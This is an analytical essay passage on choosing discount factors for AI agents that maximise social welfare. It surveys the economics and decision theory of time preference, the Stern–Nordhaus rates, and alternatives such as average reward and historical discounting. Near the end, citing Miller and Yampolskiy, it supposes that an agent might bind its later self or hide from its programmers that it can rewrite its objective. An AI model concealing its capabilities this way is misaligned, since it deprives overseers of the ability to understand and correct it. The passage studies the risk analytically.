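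Discounting also raises a problem about how to weigh past welfare. If the same constant rate applied in both directions, a death in 1626 would have been about 300 million times as bad as a death in 2026. If the rate applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their decisions, because two benefits that they weighted differently in advance will count equally once both are past. Greaves concedes that this regret is less serious than abandoning a plan halfway. The problem hardly matters for an agent that maximises discounted social welfare, because the sum includes only future welfare.

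### One life and many lives

Discounting within one life differs from discounting other people's lives. If Ana spends her savings now and is poor at 80, she has harmed herself, whereas if her generation empties an aquifer, it harms other people.

One defence of discounting applies only within a single life. People may care less about their distant future because less of their present self will survive to experience it. At 80, for example, Ana will share fewer memories, plans and traits with her present self than she will next year. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls this the best justification available, but argues that the standard version still fails because it can justify only a form of discounting that leaves the person open to exploitation. Whether or not he is right, the defence does not justify discounting other people's welfare, because a stranger born next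 year is no more psychologically connected to Ana than one born in 2400.

Respect for liberty also applies only to some decisions. It is a good reason to let Alice buy her doughnut. But Robinson, following the philosopher John Broome, points out that liberty protects a person's own act of choosing. If the government is going to make a decision anyway, there is no private choice to protect, and it should do what is best for the people affected. For example, no resident can decide alone whether to repair the town's water main.

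A designer might therefore want to allow some discounting within lives and none between them. Mintz-Woo cites a model by the economist Partha Dasgupta that does this, with separate rates within and between generations. The alignment definition has only one γ. If that γ is 0.95 a year, welfare in 2076 has a weight of about 0.08, whether it belongs to someone who is 20 today or to someone born in 2070. The 20-year-old's own preferences might conceivably justify that low weight, but the person born in 2070 has expressed none. (Read literally, with a population that never changes, the definition contains only people of the first sort.)

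Economists have also disagreed about whether discounting discriminates by date of birth. Simon Dietz, Cameron Hepburn and Nicholas Stern argued that a pure rate of 2 per cent gives someone born in 1972 twice the ethical weight of someone born in 2007. Spackman (2011), in *Government discounting controversies*, calls this misleading, because at any given date the formula gives everyone alive equal weight. He is right about each date, but people born later still get less weight when compared with others at the same age. At 2 per cent, an agent choosing between equally good treatments for today's 40-year-olds and the 40-year-olds of 2061 would treat today's, unless the later treatment helped twice as many people.

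### Survival as a discount factor

Some good reasons for giving the future less weight have nothing to do with pure time preference. One is that humanity may not survive. Suppose that there is a constant probability p of extinction each year, and that no policy can change it. The probability of surviving t years is (1−p)^t. If welfare in year t is W when people survive and 0 when they do not, its expected value is

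(1−p)^t × W

A discount factor of γ = 1−p gives the same weights, so an agent that cares equally about welfare at every date will act as if it discounted the future. If it also has pure time preference, the two factors multiply.

Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare only because humanity might go extinct. He assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which implies a chance of almost 10 per cent within a century. Spackman thinks the yearly figure may be too low. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century. That corresponds to a risk of about 0.7 per cent a year, if policy could not affect any of the dangers Rees considered.

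This condition is crucial for an agent that governs. In a society with a constant annual welfare of 6 and an extinction risk of 0.7 per cent a year, a programme might cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. With no pure time preference, the expected total welfare is 6/0.007, or about 857, without the programme and 6/0.001, or 6,000, with it. If the designer instead leaves extinction out of the world model and sets γ to 0.993, the agent calculates a total of about 857 in both cases and finds no benefit in the programme. Dangers that policy can affect, such as war and engineered disease, therefore belong in the world model and not in γ.

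A policy can fail to bring its expected benefits even if humanity survives. For example, a flood barrier does no good if the town has moved. Mintz-Woo therefore argues that Stern's reasoning should lead to a discount rate higher than the risk of extinction alone. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on this basis, as an allowance for outcomes that lie outside the model. This is a reasonable argument for setting γ slightly below 1, but the right allowance depends on what the model omits, so it should shrink as the model improves. It also varies from policy to policy, so a single γ can only approximate it.

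Other economists have based the discount rate on the individual's risk of death, which is about 1 per cent a year in rich countries. Spackman finds this rationale weak. If people care about those who will outlive them, their own deaths are no reason to discount, whereas people who care only about themselves should give almost no weight to welfare a century away, when nearly all of them will be dead. A constant rate of 1 per cent fits neither attitude, since it still gives welfare in 100 years a weight of 0.37.

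### The Ramsey equation

The Ramsey equation combines pure time preference with the smaller benefit that people get from an extra pound as they grow richer:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for money, ρ is the pure discount rate on welfare (many economists write δ) and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. An extra pound loses value as people get richer, by about η (eta) per cent for each 1 per cent rise in consumption.

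The equation takes four steps to derive, with all rates compounded continuously:

1. After t years of growth, consumption is e^(gt) times today's level.
2. An extra pound then adds e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today.
3. Pure time preference multiplies that welfare by e^(−ρt).
4. The pound's total weight is e^(−(ρ+ηg)t), so the discount rate for money is ρ + ηg.

Greaves uses a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun to show what a value of η means. One person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. The government takes £40,000 from the richer person, but three quarters of it is lost, so the poorer person receives £10,000. Anyone who thinks this transfer makes society neither better nor worse has an η of about 1.2. Someone who thinks it makes society better has a higher η.

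According to Mintz-Woo, economists usually put ρ between 0 and 1.5 per cent, η between 0.5 and 4, and g between 1 and 3 per cent. These ranges give values of r from 0.5 to 13.5 per cent, and nearly all the variation comes from ηg. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, observes that one can account for future wealth without a separate discount rate for time. The utility functions in the alignment definition already do this, so none of the variation from ηg belongs in γ.

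Keeping growth out of γ also protects against a wrong forecast. If people become poorer, g is negative, and an extra pound does more good later than it does now. The utility functions will reflect this, but an agent whose γ includes an assumed growth rate of 2 per cent will still discount these people's welfare as if they had become rich.

### Favouring people close to us in time

A designer who accounts for risk and wealth separately still needs a reason to include pure time preference. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that because ordinary morality allows people to favour their family and friends over strangers, a generation may favour itself and its near descendants over people in the distant future. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, calls this discounting for kinship. The title comes from Stern, who, as Mogensen recounts in a talk with almost the same title,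 thought this was the only ethical argument for a positive rate with "some traction". Mogensen answers Parfit's objections but finds several limitations, which he argues largely disappear in decisions that concern the whole global community, such as climate policy. The argument therefore gives less support to discounting by an agent that governs a single town or country.

Cowen and Parfit (1992) replied to arguments of this kind by comparing time with distance. People have stronger obligations to their families, who often live nearby, but nobody concludes that obligations should shrink by some percentage per mile. Spackman answers that governments do give foreigners less weight than their own citizens. He agrees that a rate based on distance would express this poorly, since British people may care less about the Congolese than about the French, but more about New Zealanders.

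Spackman's answer supports partiality, but it also suggests a problem with expressing it through a constant γ. People may feel closer to their grandchildren than to their great-grandchildren, but they hardly feel closer to strangers born in 300 years than to strangers born in 400. Yet a discount rate of 5 per cent a year gives the later strangers less than a hundredth of the weight of the earlier ones. Weights based on affection would probably fall for a few generations and then level off.

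Cowen and Parfit, along with several later philosophers, give a more general reply, which Greaves also reports. People can consider later welfare equally valuable without being obliged to maximise total value. A mother can accept that a stranger's child matters as much as her own and still be entitled to feed her own child first. Similarly, people could value all generations equally while keeping some freedom to look after themselves.

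This reply works for people but not for an agent that satisfies Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, because such an agent must always maximise discounted social welfare. A designer who wants to value all generations equally and still give the living some priority has to change the definition, for example by limiting the sacrifices that the agent may impose. Lowering γ also gives the living priority, but it does so by treating later people's welfare as less valuable, which Cowen and Parfit reject.

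### The burden of saving

Arrow also thought that equal weight for all generations demands too much. He calculated that, in plausible circumstances, it would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. The reasoning follows from the Ramsey equation. Suppose that all growth comes from saving, and that capital earns a return of r. A society that saves a share s of its income then grows at a rate of g = s × r. On the best plan, the return on capital equals the discount rate for money, so r = ρ + ηsr. Solving for s gives

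s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

With ρ at zero, the savings rate is 1/η, whatever the return on capital. With a return of 5 per cent, it takes these values:

| Pure discount rate | Share of income saved, η = 1.5 | Share of income saved, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 47% | 23% |
| 3% | 27% | 13% |

A positive ρ does reduce the burden, but so does a higher η. Dasgupta therefore kept ρ near zero and concluded that η must be higher than Arrow assumed. Dietz and others questioned whether all growth comes from saving. If technology would make later people richer anyway, the present generation has less reason to sacrifice for them. On either view, a designer would correct the utility functions or the world model and leave γ unchanged.

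The philosopher John Rawls objected that discounting in order to soften the demands of utilitarianism would only "mitigate the consequences of mistaken principles". Parfit agreed that if people believe no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, they should adopt that belief as their rule. Discounting and a limit on sacrifice lead to different decisions when a small sacrifice now would prevent a large loss later. Suppose that giving up 1 unit of welfare today would prevent a loss of a million units in 400 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that loss has a present value of only 0.003 units, so the agent does nothing. An agent with no pure time preference and a limit on sacrifice would act, since giving up 1 unit is hardly excessive.

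Spackman raises the problem for benefits that do not become less valuable as people get richer, such as the survival of a species or the elimination of a disease, so economic growth does not solve it. If eliminating a disease brings 1 unit of welfare a year for ever, it is worth 20 units with a γ of 0.95 and 1,000 with a γ of 0.999. A near-zero rate would therefore justify far larger sacrifices than societies now make. Spackman adds "rightly or wrongly", and present behaviour is a difficult test to use because societies may spend too little on such things precisely because they discount.

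The philosopher Joseph Heath extends the argument about saving. If investment keeps producing growth, a society that maximises undiscounted welfare can always do better by postponing its enjoyment a little longer, so it might never enjoy anything. Discounting does not reliably prevent this. With a γ of 0.95, waiting is still better whenever it raises later welfare by more than about 5.3 per cent a year. In the alignment definition, the cap on utility solves the problem for any γ below 1. As people approach the maximum, the gain from waiting another year shrinks until it no longer makes up for a year of austerity.

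Heath also defends pure time preference as a division of labour. Countries look after their own territory, partly because they know it best and can help there most easily. Similarly, each generation might be mainly responsible for itself and the next one or two. This argument is more persuasive as a reason for helping later generations less than as a reason for harming them. A town may leave its neighbour to maintain its own roads, but may not empty sewage into its river. People in 2150 cannot look after an aquifer that an earlier generation has already drained. The agent's world model should already account for distant benefits being uncertain or hard to achieve.

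### Preferences of the living

The remaining defence is that a democratic government must respect what its citizens want. Spackman makes the strongest version of this case. He argues that public decisions mostly allocate resources the present generation has produced, and that it is extremely elitist to spend them in ways that conflict with people's informed preferences. He complains that advocates of near-zero rates merely assert their position or attack weak alternatives to it. He says they keep attributing a positive rate to myopia or impatience, when it actually reflects people caring more about those they feel socially closer to.

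That complaint has some force against Ramsey, but it also undermines Berdoz and Wattenhofer, who appeal to the impatience that Spackman thinks irrelevant. On his view, a designer needs to know how much people care about later generations, and he knows of no solid data on that. In one much-cited series of studies, people judged saving one life now equivalent to saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years, which implies yearly discount rates of about 7.4 and 3.9 per cent. A later study by Shane Frederick found that the results depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.

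Rawls saw nothing undemocratic in criticising what a majority wants. Someone can support democracy as the best form of government and still think a particular decision unjust, especially when the people it harms are not yet alive to object. The argument came up again after Stern's review, when the economist William Nordhaus accused Stern of imposing his own ethics on the world, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". According to Greaves, Broome and others replied that a report like Stern's contributes to democratic debate rather than announcing its outcome.

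The democratic argument is more convincing as a case for letting citizens choose γ than as a case for any particular value. Citizens may well have the right to set γ by a vote, but each voter would still have to decide whether people in 2126 matter less than people today. She couldn't settle that by consulting her own impatience or by predicting how the majority will vote.

### Stern, Nordhaus and official rates

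Stern recommended immediate and widespread action against climate change, while Nordhaus preferred to increase action gradually. Their discount rates account for almost all of the difference. Stern accepted the ethical case against pure time preference and kept only an allowance for the risk of extinction. Nordhaus wanted rates consistent with the returns people actually earn on investments. Spackman notes that Nordhaus had earlier proposed a pure rate of 3 per cent and later used about 1.5 per cent.

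| | Rate on welfare | Yearly γ | Half-life | Weight on welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 0.999 | 693 years | 0.90 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 0.985 | 47 years | 0.23 |

An agent with either γ would ration the groundwater in the earlier example, where the switch point was 0.966. But if free pumping took longer to empty the aquifer, anywhere between 47 and 693 years, the agent with Nordhaus's rate would pump and the one with Stern's would ration.

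The two economists differed more on how much to discount money. Stern assumed an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent a year, so his discount rate for money was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 per cent. Greaves gives Nordhaus's rate as 5 per cent. A pound received in 100 years therefore had a weight of about 0.25 for Stern and 0.008 for Nordhaus.

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate for money can be observed. If the market return is 4 per cent, Stern's other assumptions require either a pure rate of 2.7 per cent or an η of 3. Greaves replies that this holds only if society already saves the right amount and market prices include every cost to other people. Market prices omit the cost of climate change. Returns on investment still matter, because money spent on one project is not available for a better one. But an agent that compares all its available policies accounts for this without any change to γ,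 since investing in the better project is one of those policies.

Experts generally favour low pure rates. In a 2018 survey of more than 200 of them by the economist Moritz Drupp and three co-authors, the most common answer for the pure rate was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the average was 1.1 per cent. Despite their disagreements, more than three quarters accepted a 2 per cent discount rate for money. Spackman had earlier found that economists who reject a near-zero rate on welfare roughly agreed on about 1.5 per cent, but that figure includes an allowance for risks that project appraisals usually omit. The survey shows that 5 per cent would be an unusual choice for the pure rate, although a survey of experts cannot settle an ethical question.

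Governments mostly publish discount rates for money, and these vary widely. When Robinson wrote in 1990, American federal agencies had to use 10 per cent, which gives a benefit 100 years away less than a ten-thousandth of the weight it would have today. In 2023 the US government lowered the main rate for assessing regulations to 2 per cent, but in 2025 it went back to guidance from 2003 that uses 3 and 7 per cent. Some governments use lower rates for distant effects. Greaves cites British guidance from 2003 that used 2 per cent for effects 126 to 200 years away, and a French report from 2005 that recommended 2 per cent for effects more than 30 years away.

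Pure time preference may be only a small part of an official discount rate. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's guidance set the standard rate at 3.5 per cent, made up of 2 percentage points for economic growth, 1 point for catastrophic risks and half a point for pure time preference. A designer who converted the full 3.5 per cent would get a yearly γ of 0.966, almost exactly the switch point for the groundwater. The half point alone gives a γ of 0.995 and a half-life of 139 years.

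## Choosing between exponential discounting and its alternatives

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the size of the pure discount rate, but both kept it constant from year to year. Many economists regard a constant rate as a requirement of rationality. If they are right, a designer only has to choose the rate; otherwise, the designer also has to choose a form of discounting, and one option is not to discount at all.

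### Koopmans's axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the formal argument in 1960. He listed conditions that a person's preferences between endless streams of consumption should meet. Small changes in a stream should not cause jumps in how much she values it, and what happens in the first year should not affect how she ranks the years after it. His most important condition, stationarity, is that if two streams share the same first year, she should rank them the same way when that year is removed and everything else happens a year earlier.

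If preferences take the form of a weighted sum of welfare (Koopmans needed a stronger independence condition for this), stationarity makes w_t, the weight on year t, exponential in t.

1. Suppose that she is indifferent between a benefit of a in year t and a benefit of b in year t+1. Then w_t × a = w_(t+1) × b.
2. By stationarity, she is still indifferent if both benefits come a year later. Then w_(t+1) × a = w_(t+2) × b.
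3. Each weight is therefore the same fraction, a/b, of the weight before it. That fraction is γ.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes the appeal of this result as a carrot and a stick. The carrot is that the axioms look plausible, and the stick is Strotz's earlier proof that other forms of discounting can make people reverse their plans, which lets others exploit them.

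Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example of such a reversal. An agent weights money t days away by 1/(1+t) and can have either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. A trader could charge the agent a small fee on Monday to swap a claim to the 16 for a claim to the 30, and another on Tuesday to swap it back, leaving the agent with its original claim, less two fees.

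### What the consistency argument proves

The philosopher Craig Callender found a gap in this argument. Stationarity concerns two choices made at the same moment, so a person can violate it without later reversing a preference. Suppose Ana prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away. Her preferences violate stationarity, but if she still wants to wait when the year has passed, she has not reversed anything and nobody can exploit her.

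Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, uses three conditions that the economist Yoram Halevy had distinguished:

- **Stationarity:** at any one moment, postponing both rewards equally does not change the preference between them.
- **Consistency:** the preference between two rewards with fixed dates does not change as time passes.
- **Invariance:** the preference does not change if the decision and both rewards all move to a later date together.

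Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. The exponential form therefore follows from consistency and invariance together, but not from consistency alone. This distinction matters in practice because a substantial number of people violated invariance when researchers tested it.

For example, in 2026 a planner might permanently set the weight of each calendar year to 1/(1+t), where t is the number of years after 2026. In 2036 it would still give 2037 eleven twelfths of the weight of 2036, as planned. Its plans never reverse, so it satisfies consistency. Its hyperbolic weights violate stationarity because, in 2026, it gives 2027 only half the weight of 2026 but gives 2037 eleven twelfths of the weight of 2036. It also violates invariance, because an identical planner that started in 2036 would give 2037 half the weight of 2036. It is hard to see why 2026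 should have this special role forever, but that objection is different from saying that the planner is inconsistent.

Stationarity is also less compelling than it looks. Someone might prefer fish, vegetables, fish on three successive days to vegetables, fish, vegetables. Stationarity requires her to keep this preference if she will also eat fish the day before, even though she would then have fish twice in a row. The earlier draft of Callender's paper stipulates that she would enjoy the second fish as much as the first, so she would switch because she likes variety rather than because she is full, and liking variety is not irrational.

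Callender offers a better foundation for stationarity. If neither the calendar date nor the distance from the present matters in itself, consistency and invariance follow, and so does exponential discounting. But anyone who accepts this principle has reason to question discounting at all, because Callender notes that a stricter version of it implies a discount rate of zero, which also keeps plans consistent. The consistency argument can therefore count against hyperbolic discounting, but it gives no reason to prefer a γ of 0.95 to a γ of 1.

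### A discount factor that depends on the situation

Strotz's result also assumes that the weight on welfare depends only on how far away it is. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked what rational preferences look like without this assumption. He starts from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, under which an agent ranks gambles by their average utility. The other three concern plans:

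- The agent is indifferent between two plans that differ only in what it would do in situations that never arise.
- The agent ranks future plans in the same way just before it takes an action and just after, as long as it has not yet learned the result. This is dynamic consistency.
- If the agent follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of following the first plan for ever as n grows.

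From these axioms Pitis derives the equation

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where the agent takes action a in state s, reaches state s′ and then follows plan Π. The derivation is simple. The agent has one utility function for plans before the action and another after it, and dynamic consistency makes both rank the plans identically. In expected utility theory, two such functions can differ only in their zero point and their scale. The difference in zero point is the reward, R, and the difference in scale is the discount factor, Γ. The axioms do not require the scale to change by the same amount after every action. Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the agent discounts in the long run.

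If the discount factor Γ can vary between steps, the designer can set it closer to 1 for a one-day step than for a one-month step. This solves the earlier problem of an agent that acts monthly in quiet times and daily in an emergency.

Pitis also shows that a fixed γ can misrepresent preferences that seem reasonable. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. He values staying on the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100, and he also assigns values to several routes with jumps. If γ is 0.9, the rewards that match his values for the high path and the routes with jumps give the middle path a value of −20 and the low path −30. This ranks the best path last, and every other fixed γ below 1 also produces the wrong order.

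For any γ below 1, a designer can in theory find rewards that give the best plan its correct value. But this requires already knowing that value, and the resulting model may still rank inferior plans wrongly. A designer of a discounted welfare objective can't adjust the rewards this way anyway, because the reward has to be society's welfare.

The drawback of Pitis's approach is that the designer has to justify many discount factors instead of one. The designer has a good reason to let the factor depend on the length of the step. If the factor varied without such a reason, people would count for less merely because of what happened before they lived.

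### Ranking endless futures without discounting

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, include undiscounted objectives in the same framework. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two futures an agent will experience, and one must start a step later. An agent with a discount factor below 1 for that step would rather delay the worse future, while an agent with a factor of 1 doesn't care which is delayed, even if one is much better.

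When the factor is always 1, totals can be infinite, so Bowling and colleagues compare running totals. They prefer a policy if its running total eventually moves ahead and never falls behind again. This rule ranks a permanent welfare of 8 above a permanent welfare of 2, but it cannot rank every pair:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in town A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
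| Welfare in town B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A's lead in the running total | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the pattern continues, neither town ever takes a permanent lead. An agent with a discount factor γ below 1 prefers town A by (1−γ)/(1+γ), but this margin approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that the difficulty extends beyond this rule. Under the principle of equal treatment, a future is just as good if two generations swap their levels of welfare. Under the Pareto principle, a future is better if some generation gains and none loses. Diamond proved that no complete ranking of endless futures satisfies both principles if small changes in welfare can have only small effects on the ranking.

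Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist if Diamond's condition about small changes is dropped, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can explicitly construct one. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without Diamond's condition, no formula can give every endless future a number and satisfy both principles.

The conflict is easy to see if equal treatment also applies when infinitely many generations exchange places. Suppose welfare alternates forever between 0 and 1, starting with 0. Raising the first generation to 1 is an improvement under the Pareto principle. But both futures contain infinitely many generations at 0 and infinitely many at 1, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and they are equally good under equal treatment.

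A designer who wants an agent to maximise a number must therefore give up one of the principles, at least if every endless future is possible. Exponential discounting violates equal treatment, while the long-run average, the most common undiscounted alternative in reinforcement learning, violates the Pareto principle.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

The long-run average is the limit of total welfare over T years divided by T, as T grows. Maximising it prevents some of the worst choices that discounting allows. Sixty perfect years followed by nothing have a long-run average of 0, so an agent that maximises the average will prefer a permanent welfare of 0.95. It will also ration the groundwater, no matter how long pumping could continue, because the long-run average is 6 with rationing and 2 with pumping.

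However, welfare during any finite period has no effect on the average. A thousand years with a welfare of 0 followed by a welfare of 8 for ever has the same average as 8 for ever, so the agent has no reason to spare people the thousand years. The criterion also cannot rank policies if every year carries some fixed risk of extinction that no policy can remove. Extinction then happens eventually, and if welfare is 0 afterwards, every policy has an average of 0.

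A second comparison, called bias, can break ties between policies with the same average. It adds up how far welfare departs from that average over time. In the example, the thousand bad years produce a bias of −8,000, so the agent avoids them. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a series of increasingly selective tests of this kind, ending with Blackwell optimality.

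A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy also has the best possible long-run average reward, but *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that a policy with the best average is not always Blackwell optimal. Most algorithms still need a specific γ, even when the designer adopts Blackwell optimality as the criterion. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also Blackwell optimal, and proves that it exists in every finite Markov decision process. In the groundwater example, if the only options are to pump or ration, the threshold is 0.966, the γ at which the optimal choice switches between them.

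Rounding errors make it unreliable to set γ extremely close to 1 when the threshold is unknown. With a γ of 0.999999999, a permanent welfare of 8 per year has a discounted total of 8 billion. A computer that keeps seven significant digits cannot register a loss of 5 in a single year, so in practice it may compare only average welfare. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* therefore recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1.

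The table applies four objectives to the same choices. The running total is the undiscounted rule that Bowling and colleagues use.

| Choice | γ = 0.95 | Running total | Long-run average | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump groundwater for 20 years, or ration it | Pump | Ration | Ration | Ration |
| Sixty perfect years then 0 for ever, or 0.95 for ever | Sixty years | 0.95 for ever | 0.95 for ever | 0.95 for ever |
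| One benefit this year, or the same benefit next year | This year | Tie | Tie | This year |
| 0 for 1,000 years then 8 for ever, or 8 for ever | 8 for ever | 8 for ever | Tie | 8 for ever |
| 1 for a million years then 6.001 for ever, or 6 for ever | 6 for ever | 6.001 later | 6.001 later | 6.001 later |

The last row shows that under each of the three patient objectives, a permanent improvement that nobody would notice outweighs a million years of misery. Blackwell optimality is the best of the three at breaking ties, and it favours earlier people only when two policies are otherwise equal. But a designer who adopts it would need a separate limit on how much the agent may require any generation to give up.

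### Agents that disagree with their later selves

Hyperbolic discounting describes how people discount better than a constant γ, and it gives the distant future more weight. With k = 0.05 per year, welfare a century away has a weight of about 0.17, compared with 0.006 for a yearly γ of 0.95. But infinite totals remain infinite, because the hyperbolic weights, like the
series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up without limit. Miller and Yampolskiy write their agent's objective as an infinite sum with these weights, so it has no finite value if the agent's utility stays at a fixed level above zero.

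They are mainly interested in how such an agent would treat its later self. The agent in their example knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will take the 16 instead of waiting for the 30 as planned. If it can rewrite its own objective, it can replace the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the two payments are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, and the agent waits.

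The rewritten agent resembles the planner that fixed its weights in 2026, and it becomes more patient over time. On the day of the change, it gives the next day half the weight of the present one. After 98 days, it gives the next day 99 per cent of the weight of the then-present one. Tests of its patience at the start would therefore reveal little about its later behaviour.

An agent that can't or doesn't want to rewrite its objective may try to bind its later self instead. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest it could take away its later self's resources, or make that self less intelligent and less well informed so that it defers to the earlier plan. They also think an agent might delay rewriting itself to hide from its programmers that it can. They derive these possibilities from economic theory, not from observing any system. Still, a governing agent could easily bind itself through laws it can't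 repeal, which would also bind citizens. Miller and Yampolskiy do not consider time-inconsistent preferences irrational, but they advise programmers to avoid them.

### Odds that do not change with delay

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective in which delay matters less. Their agent tries to preserve people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, rather than maximise welfare. It estimates the discounted probability that a person could attain each goal, then squares these probabilities (in the version they favour), adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose freely between eight certain outcomes therefore has a power of 3. The agent then combines power across people and over time, giving extra weight to those who have least.

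The agent does not always take the action with the highest score. It chooses at random, and the odds between two actions depend on the difference between their scores. The logarithm matters because of this random choice. Suppose that two actions have values of 8 and 4, and that a delay then multiplies both by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35:

| | Values | Odds if the score is the value | Odds if the score is its logarithm |
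|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 8 and 4 | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Ten steps of delay | 2.79 and 1.39 | 2.6 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Here the odds are 2 raised to the difference in scores. Because of the logarithm, a delay subtracts the same amount from both scores and leaves the odds unchanged. Without it, the agent would be almost indifferent to distant consequences, because their discounted values hardly differ. Heitzig and Potham argue that using the logarithm discourages the agent from disempowering people even in the distant future. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of their proposal, uses power laws to make the odds similarly independent of delay.

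This solves only a narrow problem. A delay that applies equally to every option does not affect an agent that always picks the best action, since multiplying all the values by the same number does not change which is highest. The logarithm also does not help when one option brings early gains and the other late ones, as with the groundwater. Heitzig and Potham assume that the agent prefers power to come sooner, and they keep a discount factor below 1 for the trade-off between near and distant power. They have analysed the objective only in simple theoretical cases, so its effect on a real system is unknown.

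### Citizens with different discount factors

So far each objective has belonged to a single agent or planner. Suppose instead that a society has two citizens, one with a yearly γ of 0.9 and the other with 0.99, and an agent averages the weights they give each future year. The one-year factor in the table is the average weight on the following year divided by the average weight on the year shown.

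| Years from now | Impatient citizen's weight | Patient citizen's weight | Patient citizen's share | One-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 72% | 0.965 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.818 | 87% | 0.978 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 99% | 0.989 |

The society's plan is not time-consistent, even though both citizens are. Suppose the agent can provide a benefit of 100 in year 20 or 103 in year 21. Today it plans to wait, because 103 × 0.978 is about 100.8, which is more than 100. If it averages the citizens' weights afresh when year 20 arrives, the 103 is worth 103 × 0.945, or about 97.3, so it takes the 100. The impatient citizen still prefers the 100 and the patient one still prefers the 103, as they did at the start.

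*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of an agent that keeps putting off its own plan. The agent adds together two objectives, play and work, each with its own discount factor γ. Each step of play brings a reward of 0.5, with a γ of 0.5, and each step of work brings 0.3, with a γ of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing forever is worth 1.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

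Pitis proves that no rule for combining preferences can avoid this problem if it ignores the past. He assumes that each person and the group satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and dynamic consistency, and that the group is indifferent between two plans whenever everyone in it is. He also requires that the rule work for any mix of discount factors and that everyone's preferences have some influence. The proof has three main steps:

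1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the group's value for a plan must be a weighted sum of the individuals' values, with the same weights in every state.
2. Take two plans between which the first person is indifferent and the second is not. Only the second person's preference affects how the group compares them, so the group must discount the difference at the second person's rate.
3. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, the group must also discount at the first person's rate. It can do both only if the two rates are equal.

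His remedy is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor, and it never resets the weights. In the example, after one step of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Playing again before working is now worth 2.68 and working at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent stores only one extra number for each objective.

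With this remedy, the patient citizen in the table gradually gains influence and has 99 per cent of it after 50 years, which is hard to defend in a democracy that gives citizens equal votes. The preferences people held at the start also remain decisive for ever. Pitis himself thinks this is a strong argument against complete consistency over long periods, because a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences.

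He proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward with a fresh set, in proportions η (eta, here unrelated to the η of the Ramsey equation) and 1−η. He tests it on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play:

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
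| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With an η of 0.98, later preferences eventually take effect, and the first decision-maker loses almost nothing by giving up control of the distant future because it discounts that future so heavily. The example is tiny, though, and an agent with any η below 1 may still sometimes abandon a plan.

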